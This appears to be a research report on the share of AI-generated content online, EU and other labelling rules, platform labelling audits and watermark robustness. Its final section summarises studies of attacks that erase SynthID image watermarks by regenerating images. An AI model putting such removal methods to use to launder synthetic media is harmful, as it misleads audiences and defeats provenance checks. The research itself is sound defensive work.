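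These figures don't measure how much AI content people encounter. The difference between what is uploaded and what people encounter is clearest in music, because Deezer, a French streaming service with its own detector, publishes both numbers. Deezer (2025) reported in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of new deliveries. By April 2026 the count was about 75,000 a day, or 44%, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026). A Journal of Musical Things' *Deezer says that 50% of new music being uploaded is AI* put it at 90,000 a day in June, over half of all uploads. Deezer itself made a narrower claim in October 2026, that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days.

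AI tracks have added to human music uploads rather than replacing them. In January 2025, 10,000 AI tracks a day made up 10% of uploads, which implies about 90,000 others. In April 2026, 75,000 a day made up 44%, which implies about 95,000 others.

AI tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company flagged up to 85% of those streams as fraudulent, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* (April 2026). A few months earlier, Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025) had put the fraudulent share at up to 70%. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams when it calculates royalties. If AI tracks receive 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music make up 0.3% of all streams.

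Comparing the AI share of uploads with the AI share of streams is slightly unfair to AI music, because uploads are all new while streams cover the whole catalogue, and most new songs by people presumably find few listeners too. But the comparison shows that the AI share depends on whether uploads or streams are counted. Someone screening Deezer's uploads faces a share near 50%, so a gap in labelling matters a great deal. A listener picking a stream at random faces a share of at most 3%, and could presume that the track is human-made even without labels.

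The gap is narrower on the web. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, which include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The figure was 27.5% for the least central group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites that get far fewer links. The most central sites hold about 4% of the pages in the study, but someone following links at random would spend about 30% of their time there.

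Search engines do not necessarily filter out AI text. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing between February and August 2025. For 44% of them, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. These sites had a median position of 12, against 11 for other sites. Graphite, citing a separate study of its own, says that AI articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. Both could be right, since they looked at different search tools, but the Bing results show that people can still come across AI text when they search.

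The evidence for video is much thinner. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits online platforms, examined search results in June 2025 and found that about 25% were AI-generated. Search results are closer to what users see than a count of uploads would be, but the figure depends heavily on the search terms, and people who scroll through a recommended feed may see a very different mix. Common Crawl cannot fill the gap because it doesn't reach inside apps or behind logins, which excludes many major social platforms. Dolezal and colleagues say that web-scale counts for media other than text are "urgently needed".

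### Whether AI-edited work counts

Most new music on Deezer's busiest days is already AI-made, even counting only fully AI-generated tracks. Almost exactly half of new English articles are AI-made. AI-made content is a minority on the web as a whole, in American newspapers and in the music people listen to. No count of video is good enough to show whether most of it is AI-made.

Counting partly AI-written text as AI could change some of these answers. In newspapers, including mixed articles raises the share from 5.2% to 9.1%, still far from half. Among new articles, a few percentage points can decide whether AI articles are the majority. GPTZero, one of Graphite's three detectors, classified 6.4% of the whole sample as mixed, and Graphite counted those articles as AI. By contrast, He and Govindan deliberately excluded polished writing. When they had language models rewrite the text of 328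 human-written sites, their method flagged at most three. They also cite a 2025 study by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, that found AI content in 74% of new web pages. They group it with earlier counts that they criticise for opaque methods or unrepresentative samples, but a high figure is unsurprising if any AI content is enough for a page to count.

The choice of detector can matter as much as the definition. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 texts that people had written with a language model, which typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. Pangram also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which AI had written less than a quarter of the words. Two researchers counting "AI-edited" pages in the same sample could therefore get very different totals if they used different detectors.

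Detectors can't identify some kinds of AI help. In Schnell's example, a writer accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence, so the text looks human. If that counts as AI-made, well over half of new articles are very likely AI-made already, but no detector can confirm it. If a labelling rule covered any use of AI, nobody would know how to measure how much writing it applied to.

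## Which partly machine-made content must be labelled: the rules

Researchers who count AI text can choose a definition and state it, but lawmakers need one that thousands of publishers can apply to their own work, because regulators can fine those that apply it wrongly. The European Union has tried to provide one in Article 50 of its AI Act and in two long documents that explain how to comply.

### Who marks and who labels

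Under Article 50, companies that supply AI tools, which the Act calls providers, must put machine-readable marks in the images, video, audio and text that their tools generate or manipulate, and must give people a way to detect those marks. Professional users, called deployers, must add a visible AI label to deepfakes and to text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A hidden mark cannot replace the visible label. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

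The labelling duty does not apply to two large groups. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a platform that only hosts other people's posts is not a deployer, though the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are also exempt, including, in one of the Commission's examples, individuals who make deepfakes and share them on social media. An influencer who regularly earns money from posting counts as a professional, but a hobbyist who posts the same picture to the same number of viewers does not. The company that supplied the hobbyist's tool must still mark the file.

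Both duties began on 2 August 2026. For generative systems already on the EU market, an amending law gave providers until 2 December to start marking. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported the grace period's expiry that day. Visible labels had no grace period. Fines for breaking either duty can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most popular generators were on the market before August, so in early December their marking duty was only days old, and it was too early to tell how strictly regulators would enforce it.

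### Did the AI change the meaning?

The Act exempts a tool from marking when it only assists with "standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input. Those phrases are too vague to decide most cases, so the Commission's guidelines, published in July 2026, add a long list of examples. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

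The guidelines set no minimum percentage of AI work. Content that mixes human and AI material can count as synthetic, depending on whether the AI's changes affect its "meaning, style or intent". Marking is required when a tool summarises an article, swaps a face, clones a voice or alters someone's body shape, but not when it corrects grammar, translates a text, transcribes a conversation or removes red-eye.

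The threshold for a visible label is higher for images, video and audio, which must be deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated material that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" loosely, so a realistic but invented person qualifies, though a dragon does not. The publisher need not intend to deceive anyone, and it can be enough that one foreseeable part of the audience, such as children or elderly people, would think the content is real.

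Whether content counts as a deepfake also depends on context. A film that shows real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, since audiences expect such effects. It therefore belongs to a large middle category of content that carries a hidden mark but needs no visible label. A film with a fully AI-generated actor probably is a deepfake, though films and other evidently creative works can disclose their deepfakes less obtrusively, for instance in the credits.

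### One photograph, four uses of AI

Suppose a news agency's photographer uses a phone to take a picture of a politician speaking at a rally, and the phone uses AI to reduce image noise. Noise reduction is on the Commission's list of standard edits, so the photo needs neither a mark nor a label.

If the photographer then uses an AI tool to erase a litter bin, the picture's meaning stays the same and both exemptions should apply. Erasing a line of riot police makes the picture show a different event, so the tool's provider must mark the file and the agency will probably have to label it. Under the guidelines, removing a passer-by may be too minor an edit to create a deepfake, depending on the case.

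Next, an editor extends the background to fit a wide banner on the agency's website. Adding more sky is close to the Commission's exempt example of "pixel filling for aspect ratio adaptation", but adding more supporters makes the rally look bigger. The Commission generally treats background extension in product advertising as minor, but it warns that substantial AI editing of backgrounds in journalistic images can mislead people about what is authentic.

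Finally, someone at the agency generates the entire image of the rally from a prompt. The provider must mark the image, and the agency must label it if it looks realistic.

| What AI did to the rally photo | Hidden mark | Visible label on a news photo |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced noise | No | No |
| Erased a litter bin | No | No |
| Erased the riot police | Yes | Very likely |
| Added sky to fit a banner | Probably not | Probably not |
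| Added supporters | Yes | Very likely |
| Generated the whole scene | Yes | Yes, if realistic |

An editor who knows the picture and the story can apply these rules without much trouble. Applying them in software is much harder, because the program must add or omit a mark at the moment of the edit, before anyone has written a caption. It can detect that the user erased some people, but it can't reliably determine whether they mattered. Providers can be fined for a missing mark, so a cautious provider has good reason to mark every AI erasure, including that of the litter bin.

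Publishers have a similar incentive. In *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised organisations that publish realistic synthetic media to generally assume they must label it. The firm was commenting on a draft of the guidelines, but the advice makes sense under the final version too.

Meta turned every mark into a label, and photographers complained about seeing "Made with AI" on pictures they had only retouched. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the notice into a menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it on the post for content that AI had generated. The new wording was less misleading but also less informative, and very few people open such notices.

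### An article that AI drafted and an editor rewrote

For text, the amount of AI work matters much less than whether a person checked it. A publisher can omit the label if someone has reviewed the substance of the text and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot to draft an article about a town council's decision. An editor checks the facts, rewrites half the sentences and approves the article, and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. The newspaper can then publish it without a label. The company behind the chatbot should have watermarked the draft, but the rewriting may have left the watermark too weak to detect.

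If the editor only corrects the spelling, the newspaper must label the article, because the Commission requires at least fact-checking. If the editor reviews it properly but someone uses AI to reword it after sign-off, the exception no longer applies. Even when a reporter writes the whole article, an AI summary added by the newspaper needs a label if nobody has reviewed it.

This line is workable because editors know whether they checked an article, whereas nobody can say exactly how much of a heavily revised text a human wrote. It also covers two of the cases Schnell describes. A writer who uses AI to correct grammar is exempt, and one who rebuilds a machine draft paragraph by paragraph is exempt if the rewriting includes a real review and someone takes responsibility.

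However, readers can infer very little about a text's origin from the absence of a label. A person may have written all of an unlabelled news article, or AI may have written it all and an editor approved it. Russell and colleagues found AI text in about 9% of American newspaper articles, and the newspapers rarely disclosed it. Under the EU's rule, much of that non-disclosure would be lawful if editors had reviewed the articles. The rule also doesn't cover fiction, most advertising copy or private correspondence.

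Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a review took place. The EU's second document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), commits signatories without existing editorial procedures to set up a review policy and name whoever is responsible. It does not require them to document the review of individual texts. If a website published 500 AI articles a day under one editor's name, a claim that the editor had reviewed them all would look implausible, but a website that published ten could easily skim them without being caught.

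### "AI generated" and "AI modified"

Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published it in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Companies that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 50, while others have to justify their own methods. Providers that sign commit to marking most content that can circulate online with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs none.

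The first draft, from December 2025, required publishers to sort deepfakes and published text into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", but the second, from March 2026, dropped these categories. AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a critique of the second draft, suggested that the Commission had tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the scheme. It pointed out that a photographer who removes a power line and a propagandist who fabricates a picture of a politician both use generative AI, and that the draft gave publishers no criteria for telling such cases apart. The July guidelines have since supplied criteria, under which removing a power line from an ordinary landscape should be exempt from labelling.

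The final Code brought the distinction back as an option. It offers three free icons, worded "AI generated", "AI modified" or just "AI". The law firm Freshfields notes that the Code did not restore the common taxonomy. Signatories who use a visual label must show the letters "AI", or an equivalent in the national language where the law requires it. The Code only encourages them to say whether AI generated or modified the content, and what it changed. The Commission tested the designs on users in several EU countries and found that the versions with explicit wording were clearer and easier to notice.

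Those tests measured whether people understood the icons, not whether publishers will choose the right one. "AI generated" is for fully generated content, and "AI modified" is for content that AI has partly altered. If an artist generates a realistic street scene with AI and then repaints half of it by hand, neither label clearly fits. The scene is no longer fully generated, but "AI modified" suggests that AI altered a person's work rather than the other way round. Text has the same problem in principle, but an AI-generated article that an editor has substantially rewritten will usually need no label.

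Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, argues that the relevant question is whether AI materially changes what the content communicates, and that "real" and "fake" are too crude for beauty filters, AI captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps. Sekwenz found that the March draft left the thresholds unresolved. The July guidelines come close to adopting this test and settle some of the examples. They exempt transcriptions and require a mark for face replacement, but whether extended backgrounds need one depends on context.

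Beauty filters remain hard to classify. While the Code was being drafted, it was undecided whether influencers would have to label them and whether catalogues would have to disclose AI enhancement of products, according to Aarhus University's *AU professor leads development of new EU code to ensure transparency*, an article about Anja Bechmann, the media scholar who chaired the group that wrote the Code's labelling rules. According to the Commission, an AI-generated image that makes a product look better than it really is can be a deepfake. For faces, "cosmetic adjustments" may be too minor to count, but "substantial facial modification" requires at least a hidden mark. Many popular filters fall between the two.

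### China, California and the platforms

China's rules are broader. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) described China as the only country whose nationwide rules strictly require labels on every kind of AI-generated content in any public online space. The Chinese measures, in force since September 2025, also require platforms to check uploaded files for marks and vary the label according to the evidence, which the AI Act does not. Content is classed as AI-generated if its metadata confirms this, as possibly AI-generated if the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform itself finds traces of AI generation. Because these grades describe how sure the platform is, a retouched photo with clear metadata could get a firmer label than a completely fake one without any.

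California gives users more choice about labels. Its AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they create, and to offer users the option of a visible one. The law does not cover text. From 2027, large platforms must show people the provenance data they find in a file, and from 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users record that the device captured the image. California therefore combines marks on synthetic media with evidence of authenticity, while the AI Act requires only the marks.

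Elsewhere, platforms mostly write their own rules. Gao and colleagues searched the policy pages, help centres and official blogs of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content. Most of these applied their existing content rules to it or required disclosure, while fewer covered issues such as ownership or payment. The researchers found no agreed term for work made partly with AI, so they used "AI-generated content" for everything from AI-assisted to fully synthetic material. A creator who posts one AI-edited video on several sites may therefore have to interpret the same phrase in several ways.

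### Harm labels, graded labels or no label

The EU's icons are process labels, which tell people how content was made. The Code states that they are not meant to indicate whether the content is trustworthy. Interface's *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), a position statement from a European think tank, objects that harmless content gets the same label as a potentially misleading deepfake. Interface suggests the wording "altered by AI", but that would still be a process label.

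A harm label would instead warn that content may mislead, whatever tool produced it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already comes close. It lists prominent markings among the measures that very large platforms may use against fakes that look authentic, whether made with AI or ordinary editing software. A harm label would apply to a deceptive hand-edited photo but not to an honest AI illustration, which is probably closer to what readers want to know.

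The main objection is that someone has to decide what is misleading. Creators know whether they used AI, but platforms would have to judge the meaning of millions of posts, and their record on such judgements is poor. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels in which 37.3% of the videos examined were benign but had a warning, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had none. The EU's deepfake rule already has part of this difficulty, because publishers must judge whether content could deceive before they label it. The label then mentions only AI, so readers don't learn what the publisher decided.

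Graded labels would still describe how content was made, but would also tell people how much AI contributed. Partnership on AI's *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* argues more generally that people can judge media better if they know how it was made and edited. But grades would make labels harder to assign and to read. Bechmann warned that too much information leads users to ignore a label, and the Code's drafters could not keep even two mandatory grades. It would be easier to describe the edit itself, such as "background extended", because editing software can record that, whereas "AI-assisted" is a judgement about degree. The Code's task force is to explore an interactive layer behind the icon that would show such details, though only to people who open it.

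The remaining option is to leave routine assistance unlabelled, as the EU does and as Meta now does for minimally edited images. This rule has the best chance of lasting. Bechmann observed that using AI for all or part of a work has "almost become the norm", so if every such use required a label, nearly everything would carry one. If routine help is exempt, the number of labels depends on how often AI changes what a work conveys, which could stay fairly low even if everyone used AI tools.

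The main objection is that unlabelled work may then involve a lot of AI, and that the exempt category can grow. The Commission's description of standard editing includes changes that bring content into line with "sectoral practices", so more AI retouching could qualify as it becomes ordinary in fashion or property photography. The test of meaning limits this growth, because adding supporters to an image of a rally misrepresents its size even if many agencies do it.

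## How much AI content platforms actually label: audits

EU law requires the companies behind AI generators to mark their output but leaves platforms largely free to decide what to do with the marks, so viewers depend on both generators and platforms for labels. Most large generators now add some kind of mark, and several independent audits have measured how often platforms turn those marks into labels.

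### Which generators add marks

Google had watermarked more than 20 billion items with SynthID by November 2025, and other companies have since adopted it. OpenAI added it to images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also lists the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow "soon". Anyone can now upload an image, video or audio clip to Google's detector to check for the watermark.

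In June, Apple (2026) announced that its autumn software would put a SynthID watermark on images from its Image Playground app and on any photo that a user adjusts with Apple's AI tools. These tools include Clean Up, which removes distractions from a picture. The EU's guidelines probably don't require a mark for erasing a litter bin, but Apple plans to add one.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* reports that by early December the watermark had been extended to many older models, though six of them may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. OpenAI watermarks text only in the EU, whereas Anthropic does so worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026)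 describes a method that, like OpenAI's, uses a secret key to choose between words that would work equally well.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that communications teams who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format a press release could add an AI watermark to it. The risk is small for light proofreading, because the watermark exists only in words that Claude chose, and a few corrections may not include enough of them to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a press release that a person wrote in French and Claude translated into English will carry the same signal as one that Claude wrote from a prompt. The Commission's guidelines nevertheless exempt translation from marking. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

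Most readers can't check text for this watermark, because Anthropic limits the detector to approved organisations such as regulators, newsrooms and fact-checkers. The platform audits cover only images and video.

### Test uploads

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers in Maastricht and St. Gallen tested platforms by uploading files they knew were AI-made on 21 September 2026 and checking for labels a day later. They asked ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so the researchers had 17 files, which they posted from an empty account with standard settings. YouTube doesn't accept images, so it received only the eight videos.

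The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Using free tools, the researchers had found a machine-readable mark in 15 of the 17 files. The other two, both from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark.

| Platform | Labelled, all uploads | Labelled, uploads with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 13 of 15 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 10 of 15 |
| X | 7 of 17 | 7 of 15 |
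| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| Total | 36 of 59 | 34 of 52 |

Of the 23 uploads that got no label, 18 had a mark that the researchers could read, so missing marks explain few of the failures.

All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, but other results are hard to explain. TikTok and YouTube say they read C2PA metadata, yet both failed to label OpenAI's video, which had valid Content Credentials. TikTok also failed to label OpenAI's image. TikTok labelled a video from Adobe but not an image from Adobe, although both files had the same kinds of mark. These look like software faults or gaps in what each platform supports.

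The researchers then downloaded their posts wherever the platforms allowed it and found that most of the metadata was gone. The surviving signals were ones Google's and OpenAI's own checkers can read, presumably because both look for SynthID in the pixels. Only four of the 17 files originally had a SynthID watermark. Someone who saves an AI video from one platform and posts it on another will therefore often upload a file with no readable mark, without trying to hide anything. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote a new mark into files it had labelled. Some of YouTube's downloads also contained C2PA metadata.

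The 61% figure is close to a best case for automatic labelling because every file came straight from the generator. The test used 17 files and one account, which may have affected how the platforms treated the posts.

The online publication Indicator had already run this kind of test twice. In October 2025 it reported posting 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool. Indicator's 2026 test used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Every platform except Instagram had improved, and Google was attaching C2PA metadata more consistently.

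Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 items, or one in seven, but in the September test it labelled all five files from the same three companies. If each file had a one-in-seven chance of being labelled, all five would be labelled about once in 17,000 tries, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Meta may well have fixed a problem with its labelling. But Indicator found that results depended on which device uploaded the file, so some of the difference could come from how the two teams posted.

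### Posts already in circulation

It is much harder to measure how much of the AI content in people's feeds is labeled, because someone has to find the AI content first.

*Drowning in AI Slop* collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026, using 20 keywords. Fifteen were for subjects where fakes could do harm, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and five were AI terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Three of its researchers then examined a random subset of 500 posts, 400 of them from the harm-related keywords, with at least two judging each post.

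They first looked for clear visual signs that someone had generated or manipulated the content. If they found any, they applied the Commission's definition of a deepfake from the perspective of a viewer with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed. They identified 75 deepfakes, including fabricated war footage and invented scenes with politicians. The median deepfake had 160,000 views.

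Of the 43 deepfakes found with the risk keywords, 14 (33%) had an AI label. The study's summary describes these labels as "platform-applied", but the researchers couldn't reliably tell who had added a label on X and YouTube. Creators may therefore have added some of the 14 labels, in which case the platforms themselves labeled less than 33% of the deepfakes.

With only 43 posts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of AI posts that were labelled runs from about 20% to 47%, even if the posts are a fair sample and the researchers classified them all correctly. This uncertainty has a fairly small effect on the earlier calculation. If half of all posts are AI-made, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is between about 35% and 44%.

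The classification is a bigger worry. Before discussing their differences, pairs of researchers scored 0.59 to 0.69 for agreement on the main judgements, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five posts they had not identified as AI-made turned out to have an AI label. The platforms and the researchers presumably both missed other convincing fakes. If people who work to make fakes realistic also work to remove the marks, labels cover a smaller share of AI content than the audit found.

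Coverage was better outside sensitive subjects. Across the whole subset, 58% of the posts that were AI-generated or used other 3D rendering had either a label or a visible sign in the picture, such as a generator's logo. Posts from the AI keywords raised this figure, and creators who tag a video "madewithai" have little reason to hide how they made it. Some visible signs were easy to miss. Fourteen posts had only a small Gemini symbol in the bottom-right corner.

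In the full set of posts, labels appeared on 34% of those from Instagram, 21% from TikTok, 12% from YouTube and 5% from X. Each percentage is the share of posts that are AI-made multiplied by the share of those that are labelled, so the percentages don't rank the platforms by how well they label. A platform would have labels on 10% of its posts if 10% were AI-made and all of those were labelled, or if 40% were AI-made and a quarter of those were labelled. On all four platforms, the percentage was higher for recent posts than for old ones, which could also mean more AI content, better labelling, or both.

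People scrolling may not see a post's label. On Instagram, 40% of labels appeared only in the post's description, as did 18% on YouTube. TikTok and X displayed all their labels directly.

### Comparing the audits

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, checked the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Germany, Poland and Spain. About half the AI posts on TikTok had a label. Instagram's results included only 13 AI posts, three of them labelled. Instagram's web version showed no AI labels at the time, but Meta had added them by August 2026.

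AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, a follow-up on automated accounts, covered 354 TikTok accounts that had published more than 43,000 mostly AI-made posts. It found no disclosure on 55% of the AI content. TikTok had labelled less than 1.38%, and creators made the other disclosures. In the 2026 data, creators had added only 37% of TikTok's labels. The two studies looked at different kinds of account, but the gap is large enough to suggest that TikTok now does far more of the labelling itself.

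The sample in Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes closest to what people watched. Researchers drew 500 posts per platform in each of four countries from October 2025, weighting the selection by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers then identified the posts with false or misleading claims. Of those that were AI-generated, 16.5% had a visible label. That is half the rate for deepfakes in the other 2026 study, although a deepfake need not contain a false claim and the two measurements were a year apart.

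| Audit | Date | What it checked | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | AI posts in TikTok search results | About half |
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | AI posts in Instagram search results | 3 of 13 |
| AI Forensics | Mid-2025 | AI posts by automated TikTok accounts | 45% |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 test uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| Science Feedback | October 2025 | AI-generated misinformation, weighted by views | 16.5% |
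| Indicator | 2026 | Over 200 AI files on five platforms | 14% to 67%, by platform |
| *Drowning in AI Slop* | August 2026 | Deepfakes from risk keywords | 33% |
| *Drowning in AI Slop* | September 2026 | 59 test uploads to four platforms | 61% |

The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to show a trend. The test uploads measure only automatic labeling by platforms, while the other rows include disclosures by creators. AI Forensics counted an AI hashtag in the caption as a disclosure, and the 2026 study did not. The platforms and subjects also differ. The best evidence of a trend comes from Indicator, which repeated its own test and found that four out of five platforms had improved. The September uploads also suggest improvement, and the AI Forensics figures suggest that platforms now do some of the labeling that creators used to do. It is still unclear how much label coverage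 has improved in ordinary feeds.

### Why the EU's database can't give a coverage figure

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions to users and file each explanation in a public database. The database has no filter for labelling decisions by these four platforms. Only Instagram and X appear to use its synthetic media tag, and only Instagram's entries allow a useful breakdown. Instagram put the tag on 9.31% of its entries from January 2025 to September 2026. It had removed the post or reduced its reach in 99.97% of those cases, so the database mostly shows what Instagram suppressed.

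Adding a filter for labels would not solve the problem, because a platform makes no decision about an AI post it doesn't notice. Meta's count of 330 million labelled items also leaves out the AI posts Meta didn't notice.

A platform could estimate how much AI content it fails to label by having people check a random sample of its unlabelled posts. Outsiders would struggle to do this. The Science Feedback team asked six platforms for random samples of public posts, and only LinkedIn supplied one. Platforms' research interfaces also leave out AI labels, so the 2026 team had to scrape the posts and labels.

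### What better engineering could fix

If the platforms had recognised every machine-readable mark in the September test, they would have labelled 54 of the 59 uploads, or 92%, counting the two Luma uploads that they labelled anyway. That would be a large improvement, and it would take only ordinary software work. The platforms could also preserve marks when they process an upload, attach a new mark whenever they add a label, and show every label on the post itself. Each of these practices already exists to some extent on at least one of the four platforms.

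Platforms can also easily change their rules for creators. In August 2026, X did not require creators to disclose AI use, and Instagram's requirement did not cover images, though Meta has since added them in its new rules.

Still, 92% is below the 96.5% coverage a platform would need when AI makes up 50% of the feed to keep unlabelled posts as trustworthy as they are at 5%. The audited files were also fresh and came from well-known tools. To raise coverage further, platforms have to recognise AI content that has lost its marks or never had any.

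In May 2026, YouTube began using new internal signals to detect and label videos with significant photorealistic AI content when the creator hasn't said whether they used AI, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. The share of YouTube posts with labels rose sharply for videos uploaded from July onwards, and this change is a plausible cause.

YouTube's detection is far from complete. All eight videos in the September test were photorealistic and AI-generated, the kind YouTube wants to detect, but it missed the ones from Grok, Kling and OpenAI. It labeled the Luma video, in which the researchers had found no machine-readable mark, so its detector may have identified that one.

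YouTube lets creators remove a label if they think the detector made a mistake. The label is permanent only in a few cases, such as when YouTube's own AI tools made the video or C2PA metadata shows that it is fully AI-generated. This protects people whose real footage is wrongly labelled. Few platforms offer such protection. Gao and colleagues found that 13 of 40 platforms said they labelled AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let creators appeal when their human-made work was mislabelled. But YouTube's option also lets deceptive creators remove accurate labels, so its detector is best suited to catching people who forgot to disclose their AI use or didn't know they had to.

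### What gets harder as AI content spreads

Of the 400 posts from the risk keywords, 29 (about one in 14) were unlabelled deepfakes. If deepfakes became four times as common and the platforms still labelled a third of them, more than a quarter of such posts would be unlabelled deepfakes.

The researchers had to study many posts closely, and sometimes search the web or inspect the account, to decide whether AI had made them. As generators improve, these checks will take longer and miss more AI posts. A platform's measured labelling rate could then rise just because auditors no longer recognise the AI posts it fails to label.

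The researchers found it especially subjective to decide whether partly machine-made content and videos with several segments counted as deepfakes. Some posts were long compilations with a deepfake segment hidden among real footage. Labeling the whole compilation would cast doubt on the real footage, but without a label the fake segment passes as real.

Better watermark detection could make labels less useful for lightly edited photos. Once Apple watermarks every photo edited with Clean Up, a platform that applies the same label wherever it detects a SynthID watermark will label huge numbers of genuine pictures. Photographers objected to such labels in 2024. To avoid labeling genuine pictures this way, the platform needs to know what the AI changed. C2PA metadata can record that, but it is usually lost when someone downloads and reposts the photo, leaving only the watermark.

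## Removing and forging AI marks: technical tests

The audits found platforms ignoring marks that were still in the file. Marks can also disappear before a file reaches a platform, or appear on pictures that no AI made. The cause may be ordinary handling or a deliberate attack, and a watermark that survives ordinary handling well can fail completely against an attacker.

### What ordinary handling does

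Watermarks survive ordinary handling much better than metadata does. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight watermarks that each hide a string of bits in an image. It measured bit accuracy, the fraction of those bits that a decoder still reads correctly, which is about 50% for guessing. After noise, blur, compression or a change in contrast or brightness, average bit accuracy was still between 90% and 95%, although one older method failed completely when the brightness changed.

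Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* similarly says that its SynthID watermark should usually survive rescaling, recolouring and compression but may not survive many alterations in a row. In July 2026, a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media. According to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), fact-checkers at Snopes found the watermark in the picture even though people had been sharing it as screenshots.

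Watermarks survive AI editing less well than conventional distortions, because many AI editors redraw the picture instead of adjusting its pixels. Young and colleagues cite research in which AI editing broke watermarks that had withstood those distortions. An honest user who asks a chatbot to change the background may therefore erase the original watermark without knowing it existed.

If an AI editing tool adds its own watermark, the picture still counts as AI-made, so a simple AI label is still accurate. But *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that the new watermark can erase the old one, and whoever marks the image last can then plausibly claim to have made it. Watermarks will be overwritten more often as pictures pass through several AI tools before publication.

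Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warned that some edits may be too small for SynthID to watermark, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background. That edit is harmless, but an equally small one, such as changing a digit on a road sign, could mislead people.

### Removing an image watermark on purpose

Many removal attacks use another AI model to re-create the picture's visible content without the hidden watermark. Cao and colleagues tried nine attacks, including two of their own, on 20 SynthID-marked images from Google's Imagen 3. Eight removed the watermark from all 20 images, and the ninth, a simple one, removed it from none. The team's own attacks required no knowledge of the watermark or access to its detector, and the faster one took half a second per image.

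With only 20 images, a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. The researchers also had to rely on Google's Gemini chatbot to check whether the watermark was still there, and its answers can be unreliable. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked it repeatedly about one image from the White House. The first response identified a SynthID watermark, but a later one described the same picture as an authentic photograph. Still, chatbot error does not easily explain eight perfect scores, especially when the ninth attack scored zero under the same procedure.

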